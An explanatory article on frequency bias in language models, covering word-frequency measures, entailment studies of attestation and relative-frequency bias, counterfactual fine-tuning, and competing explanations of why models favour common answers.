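# Frequency biases in language models and the attacks that exploit them

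## What frequency bias is and how it is measured

Frequency bias is a language model's tendency to favour, or do better on, what occurred often in its training text when frequency should not matter. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program that learns from a very large body of text how to continue a piece of writing. Some words, facts and patterns appear in that text millions of times and others once or twice, and this imbalance affects which questions the model gets right.

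Entailment is the relation between a premise and a hypothesis that must be true if the premise is. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (McKenna, Li and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with a pair of sentences. "Whiskey consists chiefly of alcohol" entails "whiskey contains alcohol", but the second sentence does not entail the first. A model that accepts the invalid inference may be relying on memory of its training text, since the meaning of "contains" doesn't support the inference. If that text included the claim that whiskey is mostly alcohol, the model may affirm the claim whatever the premise, which is called attestation bias.

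Another shortcut is relative frequency bias, which means judging that a conclusion follows from a premise because the conclusion uses more common wording. This shortcut would not produce the whiskey error. "Contains" is more common than "consists chiefly of", so a model relying on frequency would correctly reject the inference from "contains" to "consists chiefly of" and accept the reverse, and would seem to understand both. But it would wrongly accept "she decanted the whiskey, so she drank the whiskey", because "drank" is much more common than "decanted". A correct answer therefore reveals little about how a model reached it, and a wrong answer is informative only if someone has worked out beforehand which answer each shortcut would give.

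### Tokens, training and probability

Models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. A common English word is usually one token, while a rare one tends to be several. Training has two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge quantity of text, mostly from the Internet. In post-training, developers train it further on instructions, on people's preferences between answers, or on reasoning problems. Claims about training frequency nearly always concern pretraining, which was much longer than post-training for the models that *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) examined.

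A pretrained model gives a probability to every possible next token, and so to any whole text: multiply the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given the tokens before it. The products soon become tiny, so researchers add logarithms instead:

$$\log P(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

A text of three tokens with probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/10 has a probability of 1/10,000, or a log probability of −4 in base 10. A log probability nearer zero means the text is more probable. Longer texts score lower just because they have more tokens, so a fair comparison needs texts of equal length or a score per word.

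Text probability differs from frequency. Most long sentences have never occurred before, yet a model gives each of them a probability based on context. *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty* (2026) compared the two measures in Pythia, a family of models with public training data. The correlation between a word's improbability under the model and its rarity was only 0.40 to 0.61. It was weaker in the larger models, and it stayed moderate whether rarity was measured in general English or in Pythia's own training text. Findings about improbable text therefore can't be assumed to apply to rare words.

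### Zipf's law and the Zipf scale

The American linguist George Kingsley Zipf observed that a word's frequency is inversely related to its rank. Lestrade (2017), in *Unzipping Zipf's law*, writes the simple form as

$$\text{frequency}_i = \frac{C}{\text{rank}_i}$$

where *C* depends on the text. The second commonest word occurs half as often as the commonest, the third a third as often. The word of rank 10 has a frequency of *C*/10 and the word of rank 10,000 a frequency of *C*/10,000, so the former is 1,000 times as common. In a million words of English "the" occurs about 70,000 times, which would give 7,000 occurrences for the word of rank 10 and seven for the word of rank 10,000.

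Real texts follow Zipf's law loosely. Moreno-Sánchez, Font-Clos and Corral (2016), in *Large-Scale Analysis of Zipf's Law in English Texts*, fitted three versions of it to more than 30,000 texts, and one version passed their statistical test on just over 40% of them. Frequency falls more steeply with rank among very rare words. *Zipf's, Heaps' and Taylor's Laws* gives an exponent above two for that region, so multiplying the rank by ten divides the frequency by more than a hundred. If anything, the simple law overstates how often the rarest words occur.

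The Zipf scale is a unit of word frequency that the psychologist Marc Brysbaert proposed, and is separate from Zipf's law. A word's Zipf frequency is the base-10 logarithm of its occurrences per billion words, so each point is a factor of ten. A value of 6 means once per thousand words, and 3 means once per million. In Robyn Speer's *wordfreq*, a software library of word frequencies, "the" scores 7.73, "word" 5.26, "frequency" 4.36 and "zipf" 1.49. The thousandfold gap in the worked example is three points.

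For phrases, researchers count n-grams, meaning runs of *n* consecutive words or tokens. "Consists chiefly of" is a 3-gram.

### Words, facts and tasks

Studies of frequency bias count different things under one name. Some count a word or token. Others count a fact or association, that is, how often two things appear together. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* defines this as a share. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) takes a key *k*, such as a named entity, and something *t* that may accompany it:

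$$\pi(t \mid k)=\frac{c_t(k)}{C(k)}$$

Here $c_t(k)$ is the number of times *t* occurs with *k*, and $C(k)$ is the total count of everything that occurs with *k*. If a drug's name occurs 900 times with "headache" and 100 times with "gout", the shares are 0.9 and 0.1, however rare the name is.

Other studies count how often a task or pattern appears. McCoy and colleagues use shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. A shift of 13, popular on web forums for hiding spoilers, is about 60 times as common in Internet text as a shift of two, though neither is harder to carry out.

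Results about one of these quantities do not carry over to another, partly because they vary independently. People constantly write out the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, which multiplies by 9/5 and adds 32. Multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31 uses numbers just as ordinary, but hardly anybody has a reason to do it. The quantities also differ enormously in size. Even a fairly rare word, with a Zipf frequency of 3, occurs about a million times in a trillion words of training text, whereas a particular fact about an obscure person may occur only a handful of times.

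Earlier studies linked frequent names to better recall of facts, but McKenna and colleagues found that frequent names made inference worse. McCoy and colleagues also distinguish input probability from output probability, which is how likely the correct answer is as a piece of text, regardless of the question. They expected output probability to matter more.

A low count also doesn't show what kind of difficulty a model faces. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey of research on rare knowledge, treats low frequency as necessary but not sufficient for the problem it describes. The survey covers languages with little written text, customs with a small presence online, the procedural rules of lower courts, and events too recent for the training text. All of these are rare, but the reasons models fail on them probably differ.

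### Estimating frequency when the training text is secret

Counting is easy when developers publish their training text. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes an index of open collections totalling five trillion tokens. On one of these collections, the index returns the exact count of an n-gram in under 20 milliseconds on average. When developers keep their training text secret, as many do, researchers count in other text and assume that the proportions are similar.

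McKenna and colleagues used Google N-grams, which gives counts of word sequences in digitised books. They averaged the years 1950 to 2019, removed names, reduced verbs to their dictionary forms, and discarded the third of cases in which premise and hypothesis were about equally common. They still call the result a crude estimate, with good reason. Pechenick, Danforth and Dodds (2015) point out in *Characterizing the Google Books Corpus* that the collection contains one copy of each book, so a single prolific author can add phrases to it without having many readers. *Diachronic semantic change in language* adds that the share of academic writing has surged. The estimates are also most erratic for infrequent words, according to *Exploring the Possibility of Peak Individualism*, and those words matter most here.

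The wordfreq library draws on a wider range of writing: for English, it covers Wikipedia, subtitles, news, books, web pages, Twitter and Reddit. For each word it drops the sources with the highest and lowest figures and averages the rest. Speer is candid that nobody knows quite how to measure the accuracy of the result. Some of the weaknesses are plain from the documentation:

- The library estimates a phrase from its parts, on the assumption that they belong together. It gives "owl-flavored" a Zipf frequency of 3.3, or about two occurrences per million words.
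- It pools long numbers by their shape and first digit, so 90210, the famous Beverly Hills postcode, gets the same value as 92222.
- The data stop at about 2021. Research Live's *Language research project ceases as generative AI has 'polluted the data'* reports Speer's reason, which is that machine-written text has made later human usage impossible to measure reliably. Newer models have learned from text that the snapshot misses.

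Tasks are harder to count than words because people seldom label them. McCoy and colleagues searched C4, a public collection of web pages, for phrases that name a task. "In alphabetical order" occurred 95,492 times and "in reverse alphabetical order" 629 times, a ratio of about 150. Using this ratio to estimate how often the tasks occur in training assumes that the undisclosed training text resembles C4 and that writers demonstrate a task about as often as they mention it. Alphabetical order is a natural default that many lists follow without comment, so the true ratio may well be higher.

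Some recent methods use the model itself to estimate frequency. *Adam's Law* (Lu, Z.L. et al., 2026) estimates the frequency of sentences from online sources, then adjusts the estimates using text that the model generates. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) uses a model's internal representations to predict how often a term occurred in its training data. A predictor fitted to one model with open training data also worked on another model without that model's term counts, so it could be useful for models whose training data is secret.

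Random errors in frequency estimates make the measured link between frequency and accuracy weaker than the real one. McKenna and colleagues mention their crude counts as a possible reason why frequency seemed to matter less than memory. Systematic errors are more troublesome. For example, a programming term that is rare in books but common on the web would appear rare in Google's counts, so models' good performance on it would seem to be evidence against frequency bias.

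### Why a correlation is not enough

Even perfect word counts would not isolate the effect of frequency, because rare words also differ from common ones in other ways. They break into more tokens, appear in fewer contexts, and tend to be more specific. Whispering entails talking, for example, and "talk" is the more common verb. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (Cheng, Wang and Steedman, 2025) found that specific verbs are, on average, less frequent than their more general counterparts. Even a model that understood meaning perfectly would therefore give entailment answers that correlate with frequency.

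Another example comes from reward models, which score answers during post-training according to how much people should like them. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) tested ten of them and found higher scores for more common words. On a query about the "best" thing, the link between frequency and score was significant in all ten. Meaning could explain part of this link, because positive words are more common in English than negative ones and a reward model should score them higher on such a query. After a statistical control for positive and negative meaning, the link on the "best" query remained significant in only two models, while on the "worst" query the number rose from seven to eight. Some of the effect is therefore probably due to frequency itself, but most of it on the "best" query may be due to meaning.

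Statistical controls remove only the differences that researchers have thought of. Experiments that change frequency while holding meaning fixed give stronger evidence. Researchers can change frequency in the input or in the training text. To change it in the input, they replace common words with rare ones without changing the correct answer, as *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) does with grammatical contrasts. Exact synonyms are scarce, so in practice researchers hold fixed only what determines the correct answer. Careful experiments also match the number of tokens.

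Changing the training text isolates the effect of frequency better. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) inserted invented tasks into the pretraining data of OLMo, an openly documented model family. They chose how often each task appeared, so its frequency could not be a side effect of how people happen to write. This method is expensive, and their largest model had 4 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is small by commercial standards.

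### Probes, attacks and the competing explanations

A probe is a test of what a model relies on. Probes for frequency bias often sort their cases into two groups. Following the bias gives the right answer in bias-consistent cases and the wrong answer in bias-adversarial cases. Both whiskey-and-alcohol inferences are consistent with relative frequency bias, and the one about decanting is adversarial to it. A model that scores much better on the consistent group is probably relying on the bias, unless the adversarial cases are harder for some other reason.

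An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a model errs, even though the correct answer has not changed. A bias-adversarial case need not be altered, because many ordinary sentences happen to go against the bias.

An attacker might exploit frequency bias in two ways. One is to make an input rarer, for instance by replacing common words in a favourable film review with unusual synonyms until a model classifies the review as negative. The other is to make an input resemble something familiar, for instance by changing one detail of a famous riddle so that the usual answer is wrong. A filter for unusual vocabulary might stop the altered review but would not stop the riddle, because all its words are common.

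Researchers have offered three explanations of the bias, which are not mutually exclusive. McKenna and colleagues, and later Cheng and colleagues, argue that models use word frequency as a substitute for inference. McCoy and colleagues attribute the bias to the training objective, because a model trained to predict text tends to produce probable text when the answer is uncertain. Huang and colleagues argue that common tasks take up a model's limited capacity during training, and that what the model learns about rare tasks is lost before it can accumulate.

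## The view that models use word frequency in place of inference

Arithmetic provided the first prominent evidence that a model's apparent reasoning might depend on how common its inputs are. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022), Razeghi, Logan and colleagues tested GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and public training text. They counted how often each number occurs in that text and compared the counts with the model's accuracy. GPT-J correctly answered 432 for 24 × 18, but it answered 462 for 23 × 18, when the correct answer is 414. Over many such questions, its accuracy was more than 20 percentage points higher with 24, the more common number, than with 23.

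The main measure was accuracy on the most common tenth of numbers minus accuracy on the rarest tenth. For multiplication with two worked examples in the prompt, this gap was 77.6 points, and overall accuracy was 35.9%. The gap disappeared when GPT-J converted decades to years with eight worked examples, getting 99.6% of the conversions right. This conversion follows an easy rule, putting a zero on the end of the number, so frequency may matter most where a model hasn't learned a rule that covers every case.

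Razeghi and colleagues made no causal claim, and later work suggests that they were right not to. Singh and Strouse found in 2024 that a frontier model's arithmetic depends on how numbers are split into tokens. *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026) lists both tokenization and training frequency as factors that any comparison of numeric answers has to control for. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues, 2025) links a large share of errors in elementary arithmetic to imprecise internal representations of the numbers. If rare numbers are represented less precisely, GPT-J's errors could come from that imprecision rather than from any shortcut.

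Entailment allows a more precise test, because a frequency shortcut gives a definite yes or no for every pair of sentences. A group centred on the University of Edinburgh has used entailment tests to argue that models rely on word frequency in place of inference.

### Entailment that runs one way

McKenna and colleagues worked mainly with Levy/Holt, a collection of short sentence pairs. The two sentences in a pair name the same two entities but link them with different predicates (verbs or verb phrases). The researchers kept only the directional pairs, where one sentence entails the other but not the reverse. "Defeat" entails "play", for instance, but a team can play another without defeating it. Every pair appears in both orders, so the first sentence entails the second in half of the 1,784 test cases. A model that only detects whether two sentences are about the same thing will therefore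 do no better than chance.

They tested three large models of the time: Meta's LLaMA-65B, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM-540B. Only GPT-3.5 had gone through post-training after pretraining. Each prompt included four worked examples, because LLaMA and PaLM scored close to chance without them.

### Random premises

To measure attestation, the researchers first showed each model the hypothesis alone and asked whether it was true, false or unknown. They then replaced the premise with one that did not entail the hypothesis. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" entails "George Bush is a politician from Texas", but "George Bush resided in Texas" does not. A model that answers yes with the new premise is wrong, even though the hypothesis is still true and familiar.

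GPT-3.5 made this error in 41.3% of the cases where it had labeled the hypothesis true and 18.8% of the cases where it had not, a ratio of 2.2. The ratio was 1.9 for LLaMA and 2.0 for PaLM. Instructing GPT-3.5 to ignore whether the statements were true lowered its two rates to 39.0% and 17.6%, but the ratio stayed at 2.2.

Attestation bias can also cause errors in practical use. If a company puts its staff rulebook into a prompt and asks whether a rule applies, a model with this bias may affirm a rule that was common in its training text but is absent from the rulebook.

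One worry is circularity, since a model inclined to say yes about a certain sentence might say yes both times for reasons unrelated to memory. McKenna and colleagues therefore repeated a later comparison, using a majority vote of the three models to decide what counted as attested. The effect shrank for GPT-3.5 but remained large for all three.

### Generic, rare and common names

The second experiment changed the entities but not the predicates, so the correct answers stayed the same. In one version, "India exports tons of rice, so India exports rice" became "location X exports tons of food Y, so location X exports food Y". In other versions, the researchers inserted real names from news text, drawn from either the rarest 5% or the most common 5%. One rare version had Sloterdijk exporting oatmeal cookies, and one common version had Helsinki exporting Granny Smith apples.

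The table gives recall, the percentage of valid inferences that each model accepted.

| Model | Original names | Generic labels | Rare names | Common names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 68.4 | 66.9 | 63.8 | 53.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 92.3 | 75.7 | 66.5 | 55.3 |
| PaLM-540B | 76.2 | 50.8 | 58.7 | 52.4 |

All three models accepted fewer valid inferences about common names than about rare ones, the reverse of the usual finding that models do better on familiar material. McKenna and colleagues explain this by treating names as an index to memory. A famous name such as Helsinki calls up many stored statements, but "Helsinki exports apples" is not among them. They conclude that the more a model has read about an entity, the less able it is to draw new inferences about it.

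That conclusion is somewhat too strong. Precision, the percentage of a model's yes answers that are right, barely fell and sometimes rose. Half the cases are valid, so overall accuracy can be calculated from precision and recall. For GPT-3.5, it is about 68% with the original names, 66% with rare names and 65% with common ones. The other two models' accuracy also differs by about a point or less between rare and common names. The biggest change was in how often the models answered yes. With the original names, GPT-3.5 accepted 92% of the valid inferences, but also about 56% of the invalid ones.

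McKenna and colleagues' other measure, the area under the curve (AUC), supports their view better. It measures how well a model's confidence separates valid from invalid inferences, whatever the threshold for answering yes. They rescale it so that guessing scores 0 and perfect separation scores 100. On the 630 cases they used for choosing prompts, GPT-3.5 scored 43.4 with rare names and 34.2 with common ones, and the other two models also did worse with common names. Common names therefore probably harm the inference itself somewhat, though less than the fall in recall from 92.3 to 55.3 suggests.

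### Isolating relative frequency

Memory and word frequency can push a model towards the same answer, so McKenna and colleagues removed the influence of memory in their third experiment. They combined random premises with generic labels such as "location X" and "food Y". Few sentences with these labels have an attested truth value, and GPT-3.5 called only two of the hypotheses true. They then compared cases where the premise had the rarer predicate with cases where the hypothesis did. The right answer was no in both groups.

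The models wrongly answered yes more often when the hypothesis had the more common predicate, by a factor of 1.6 for LLaMA, 1.8 for GPT-3.5 and 2.0 for PaLM. With the real names restored, the models made more errors overall, but frequency had less effect on them. The researchers infer that a model uses memory when it can and otherwise relies on the wording.

These ratios are the most direct evidence for relative frequency bias, but they have two weaknesses. First, a random premise can still entail the conclusion, as it did in 9.6% of the altered cases that McKenna and colleagues inspected by hand. Common predicates tend to be general, and a general conclusion is more likely to follow from a randomly chosen premise, so these valid cases may be mostly in the group that produced more yes answers, which would inflate the ratio. Second, the test doesn't show that models compare two frequencies.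 A model that accepted any commonly worded conclusion, whatever the premise, would produce the same pattern.

### Scores with and against each bias

The last step was to measure what the biases cost. McKenna and colleagues divided the unaltered inferences into bias-consistent and bias-adversarial cases. These are their rescaled AUC scores on Levy/Holt:

| Model and names | Attestation, consistent | Attestation, adversarial | Frequency, consistent | Frequency, adversarial |
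|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, original | 65.5 | 8.1 | 42.1 | 32.3 |
| GPT-3.5, original | 85.0 | 10.8 | 53.5 | 43.2 |
| PaLM, original | 79.1 | 31.5 | 63.3 | 53.0 |
| LLaMA, generic | 52.1 | 34.4 | 55.3 | 34.9 |
| GPT-3.5, generic | 67.1 | 18.8 | 50.4 | 35.0 |
| PaLM, generic | 58.1 | 46.6 | 59.9 | 47.3 |

With the original names, going against attestation lowers scores by about 60 points on average, and going against frequency lowers them by about 10. When these models used something in place of inference, it was mostly recall. Replacing the names with generic labels cuts the attestation gap to about 26 points and widens the frequency gap to about 16, as expected from the third experiment.

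Another way to judge the frequency bias is to ask how well the rule would do by itself. In Levy/Holt, it gives the correct answer in 972 (82%) of the 1,192 cases where the two frequencies clearly differ. Guessing at random on the remaining third brings the total to about 71%, which is better than LLaMA (67%) or GPT-3.5 (68%) and a little worse than PaLM (74%). The models cannot have been applying the rule strictly, because they would then have scored near zero on the adversarial cases. Frequency seems to have biased their answers without determining them, which is how the Bayesian account in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* treats it.

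The rule also does much worse on less uniform text. RTE-1, an older collection of longer and more varied sentences, has 533 cases with a clear frequency difference, and the rule is right in 286 of them (54%). GPT-3.5 still had a frequency gap of 34 points on RTE-1, compared with 4 for LLaMA and 7 for PaLM. The account does not explain why the models differ so much.

### Training on counterfactual entailments

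If models rely on memory, one remedy is to train them on inferences where memory doesn't help. *Neutralizing Bias in LLM Reasoning using Entailment Graphs* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) builds such examples from entailment graphs, without labelling them by hand. These graphs are networks of predicates that researchers extract automatically from large amounts of text. A link in the graph records that one predicate entails another for certain types of entity, for example that a company buying a company entails owning it. Inserting named entities that make the conclusion false in the real world gives a valid inference about something that never happened, such as "Apple bought Samsung, so Apple owns Samsung".

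The researchers built bias-adversarial versions of entailment tests to measure the effect on attestation bias. In their later paper, Cheng, Wang and Steedman report that the training made models substantially better at inference and reduced hallucinations (false statements presented as fact).

Similar methods work on a related bias, the tendency to judge an argument valid because its conclusion is believable. SemEval, a recurring set of shared tests for language systems, devoted a task to this "content effect" in 2026. The organisers attribute the effect to knowledge that models acquire in pretraining. As *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) explains, the data contain 960 syllogisms balanced for validity and believability, so believability alone does not predict the right answer. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters on syllogisms with abstract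 placeholders instead of real entities. It reached 96.34% accuracy with a content effect of 2.15, where zero means that believability has no influence.

Counterfactual training does not always succeed. In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) studied problems where a model has to combine a false supposition with several facts it has stored. Simple fine-tuning often failed to teach this and damaged the stored facts. In these problems, the model must use its memory for some steps and ignore it for others, whereas in Levy/Holt it never needs its memory and can safely ignore it throughout.

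The Edinburgh researchers have also tried the opposite approach, which makes use of attestation bias. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) has a model rewrite a premise into several factual statements about different entities, then combines the model's answers about all of them. If every city that is the capital of a country is also in that country, the model's memory of those cities is evidence that being the capital of a country entails being in it.

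### What the training taught

A model can stop relying on memory without starting to reason. Cheng, Wang and Steedman asked what fine-tuning on entailment data puts in memory's place. For each pair of sentences they computed

$$\text{Bias}(\text{hypothesis},\text{premise})=\text{Freq}(\text{hypothesis})-\text{Freq}(\text{premise})$$

where Freq is the average frequency of a sentence's verbs in the wordfreq library. A positive value favours yes and a negative value favours no.

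In the entailment-graph training examples, the verbs in valid inferences had an average frequency of 36.05 in the premise and 209.1 in the hypothesis, on the paper's scale. In invalid inferences, the premise verbs were more frequent, averaging 109.35 compared with 32.84 in the hypothesis. A model could learn to answer most of these examples from verb frequency alone. In valid inferences from two standard collections, the hypothesis verbs were only slightly more frequent than the premise verbs, by 2% in RTE and 5% in MNLI.

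The researchers then fine-tuned four models, three with 7 or 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion, on the entailment-graph data and tested them on Levy/Holt. One, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B ("DeepSeek-8B" below), had been trained on the outputs of a reasoning model. The scores are unrescaled AUC, so guessing gives about 50, and the gaps can't be compared directly with those of 2023.

| Model | Consistent, before | Consistent, after | Change | Adversarial, before | Adversarial, after | Change |
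|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 74.0 | 85.2 | +11.2 | 61.7 | 62.5 | +0.8 |
| DeepSeek-8B | 73.5 | 80.8 | +7.3 | 65.0 | 62.2 | −2.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 65.3 | 83.6 | +18.3 | 57.2 | 58.8 | +1.6 |
| LLaMA-3-70B | 84.3 | 85.3 | +1.0 | 70.6 | 69.7 | −0.9 |

Fine-tuning raised scores by an average of 9.4 points on the consistent cases, where verb frequency points to the answer, and lowered them by 0.3 points on the adversarial cases. A model that had become better at inference in general should have improved on both. For the three smaller models, almost all of the gain came from the consistent cases. LLaMA-3-70B gained little on either group, but it had started with a gap of 13.7 points between them, so its greater size had not prevented the bias.

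Fine-tuning also changed which valid inferences DeepSeek-8B wrongly rejected. Before fine-tuning, these had almost the same average frequency difference (44.3) as the ones it accepted (45.6), which is little sign of a shortcut. After fine-tuning, the average for the rejected ones was −10.1, and the model rejected valid inferences mainly where the conclusion had the rarer verb.

Fine-tuning on RTE or MNLI had a different effect. For LLaMA-3-8B, the consistent score stayed at 74.0 after RTE and fell to 72.3 after MNLI, while the adversarial score dropped from 61.7 to 57.5 after RTE and 58.9 after MNLI. Cheng, Wang and Steedman take this as further evidence that models learn frequency patterns from such data. But verb frequency hardly predicts the answer in these two datasets, so there was little pattern to learn. Something else in the data that correlates with frequency may have lowered the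 adversarial scores.

### Why common words are a useful clue

Cheng, Wang and Steedman offer an explanation of why using word frequency in place of inference usually works. A specific verb entails its more general counterpart and tends to be rarer, so an inference from a rare verb to a common one is often valid. They checked the difference in frequency using pairs of specific and general verbs from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. The general verbs had an average frequency of 12.18, compared with 4.13 for the specific ones.

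The following four inferences use the same two verbs:

| Inference | Correct answer | Answer from frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Ana sprinted home, so Ana ran home | Yes | Yes |
| Ana ran home, so Ana sprinted home | No | No |
| Ana did not run home, so Ana did not sprint home | Yes | No |
| Ana did not sprint home, so Ana did not run home | No | Yes |

Negation reverses the direction of entailment but leaves the verb frequencies unchanged, so the shortcut goes from always right to always wrong. Pairs like these would make a good probe because the adversarial cases contain the same verbs as the consistent ones. A tester would need to check separately that the model can handle negation.

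The link between frequency and generality is looser than the WordNet averages suggest. A few very common verbs can dominate an average, and a threefold difference is only about half a point on the Zipf scale. The averages also don't show how often the general verb is more common than the specific one in a given pair. Generality, at least as WordNet measures it, is also only loosely linked to entailment in this data. Among the valid Levy/Holt inferences that contain a WordNet pair, the hypothesis had the general word 92 times and the specific word 65 times.

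Generality may matter more than frequency. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) lists the two-word phrases that best predict each answer in a body of entailment training data. General phrases such as "a human", "an animal" and "is outside" predict a yes. Phrases that add detail, such as "a tall" and "a sad", predict "neutral", the label for a conclusion that may or may not be true. This supports the Edinburgh account, except that "a human" is rare. It occurs 1,236 times in the data, and the answer is yes in 93% of those cases, whereas "a man" occurs 65,744 times and the answer is yes in 37%, close to the one in three expected by chance. A model trained on this data would benefit from preferring general conclusions, including uncommon ones. In most tests, that preference would look the same as frequency bias.

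Separating the effect of frequency from that of generality would require inferences in which the more general word is rarer, such as "a man survived, so a human survived" or "the museum bought the painting, so the museum acquired it". "Every man on the boat survived, so every human on the boat survived" wouldn't work, because "every" reverses the direction of the inference. A model that follows frequency should tend to reject the first two inferences, while one that follows generality should accept them. Neither Edinburgh paper reports such a comparison.

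### Other reasons for the gap

Adversarial cases could be harder for reasons unrelated to frequency. *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles* (2025) lists several features that make models more likely to answer yes, including a hypothesis much shorter than the premise and a large overlap in words between the two. The 2023 study counted whole phrases, which makes overlap and frequency hard to separate. "Exports tons of" must be rarer than "exports", because every occurrence of the longer phrase contains the shorter one. Dropping a modifier therefore gives a hypothesis that is more common, shorter and made up entirely of words from the premise. The 2025 study counts only verbs, which removes much of this problem.

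Errors in the answer key could also make models appear to have frequency bias. Nobody has published an error rate for the Levy/Holt labels, but suppose, for illustration, that 5% were wrong at random. The frequency rule agrees with most of the correct labels, so it would disagree with most of the wrong ones, which would put them in the adversarial group. About 23% of that group would then have a wrong label, against 1% of the consistent group, and even a flawless model would appear biased. Wrong labels would not fully explain the fine-tuning results, however. A real improvement in inference should still raise the adversarial score, though by less, and LLaMA-3-8B gained 11.2 points on the consistent group but only 0.8 on the adversarial group.

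The prompts may also have taught the shortcut. Both papers show the model four worked examples before each question. In one example, "John drove to the mall" entails "John went to the mall", and in another the reverse does not hold. "Go" is far more common than "drive", so these two examples fit the frequency rule, and models are good at picking up patterns from a prompt. McKenna and colleagues also gave GPT-4 the original Levy/Holt questions without any worked examples. On a score that combines precision and recall, it got 74.6 on frequency-consistent cases and 69.7 on adversarial ones, where always saying yes would get 66.7. So the gap doesn't depend entirely on the examples, but it is unclear whether they enlarge it, since this test used a different score and a stronger model.

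Frequency estimates are a smaller concern. The two papers used different sources, Google's book counts and wordfreq, and found gaps in the same direction.

### Evidence from newer models

The tests described so far used models that are several generations old, small, or both. Cheng, Wang and Steedman acknowledge that computing costs limited them to one model above 8 billion parameters. Nobody appears to have repeated the relative-frequency test on the frontier models of 2025 or 2026, so the size of the effect in current systems is unknown, though related studies give some indication.

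*Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* (2026) gave models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a new meaning for an existing word and had them translate sentences that used it. The models followed the new meaning in 70.92% of cases when the word was common and in 78.97% when it was rare. As in the finding about common names, familiarity made the models less likely to follow what the prompt stated. Larger models usually showed smaller differences, and some of them followed the new meaning nearly every time.

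A conclusion's believability also affects models' logical judgements. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models told to reason step by step and ignore plausibility often still wrote out a chain of logic that ended at the believable answer. However, *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) cites work by Kim and colleagues, who looked inside models and found reasoning mechanisms that operate regardless of content but are entangled with world knowledge. "In place of inference" may therefore be an overstatement, because a model may well both infer and use shortcuts in producing the same answer.

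*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) suggests a limit to what word frequency can explain. It examined cases where a model gives a wrong answer although the right one can be read from its internal state. The researchers removed a direction in that state that tracks how common a token is. The models shifted towards rarer words, as expected, but gave the right answer in only 1.7 to 5.4% of these cases, compared with 0.5 to 2.1% after a random change of the same size. In the newer Qwen3 models, the removal did no better than a random change. These were not entailment tests, and a single direction may not contain everything a model has learned about frequency. Still, if a preference for common words were the main cause of these errors, removing the direction should have helped more.

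The best support for the general idea comes from an experiment that changed the training text. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch and asked them questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. France appears more often in text, but Brazil is much larger. Larger countries tend to appear more often (the correlation is 0.62 on logarithmic scales), so choosing the name that appears more often is a reasonable guess, much as choosing the more common verb is in entailment.

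Early in training, the models chose the country they had seen more often. This tendency peaked at around step 200 and faded by step 1,000. The models then favoured either the first or the last country in the question. They later learned the correct comparison only if examples of the task made up at least 0.1% of the training text; with 0.01% they never did. Evening out how often each country appeared made the early frequency phase much weaker and the correct method emerge sooner, so the uneven frequencies were a cause of the shortcut. The same phases appeared in the same order in OLMo-2 models of up to 32 billion parameters, though not every phase appeared for every task.

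The small models never completely stopped using the shortcut. Late in training, they were still more accurate when the right answer was the more frequently mentioned country. But they did shift to a better method once the training text contained enough examples of the task, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that models can only use frequency. The equivalent experiment for entailment would equalize the frequencies of general and specific verbs in the training text and test whether the gap on adversarial cases closes.

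## The view that favouring common answers follows from predicting text

The Edinburgh researchers treat frequency as a shortcut that models use when they should be making inferences. McCoy and colleagues at Princeton University, including the cognitive scientist Thomas Griffiths, instead began by asking what problem a model has to solve in training, and what mistakes a good solution to that problem would cause when people use the model for something else.

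Biologists reason in the same way. Clark's nutcracker, a bird that stores thousands of seeds each year, does better on tests of spatial memory than scrub jays, which rely much less on stored food. A biologist who knew how the birds live could have predicted this difference. Biologists can predict weaknesses this way too. Humans walk upright on a spine that evolved for life on four legs, and many have back pain as a result. Training shaped language models to predict the next word of Internet text, and people now use them to do arithmetic and decode messages. If McCoy and colleagues are right, the mistakes models make on such tasks should show traces of text prediction. They call these traces "embers of autoregression", after the technical name for next-word prediction.

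### Bayes' rule and a cipher

The argument rests on Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining evidence with prior expectations. For a prompt and a possible answer, it gives

$$P(\text{answer}\mid\text{prompt})\propto P(\text{prompt}\mid\text{answer})\times P(\text{answer})$$

The last term, called the prior, is the output probability, which is how likely the answer is as text. The term before it is the likelihood, which measures how well the prompt fits that answer. The formula uses ∝ ("is proportional to") because it leaves out a constant that is the same for every answer.

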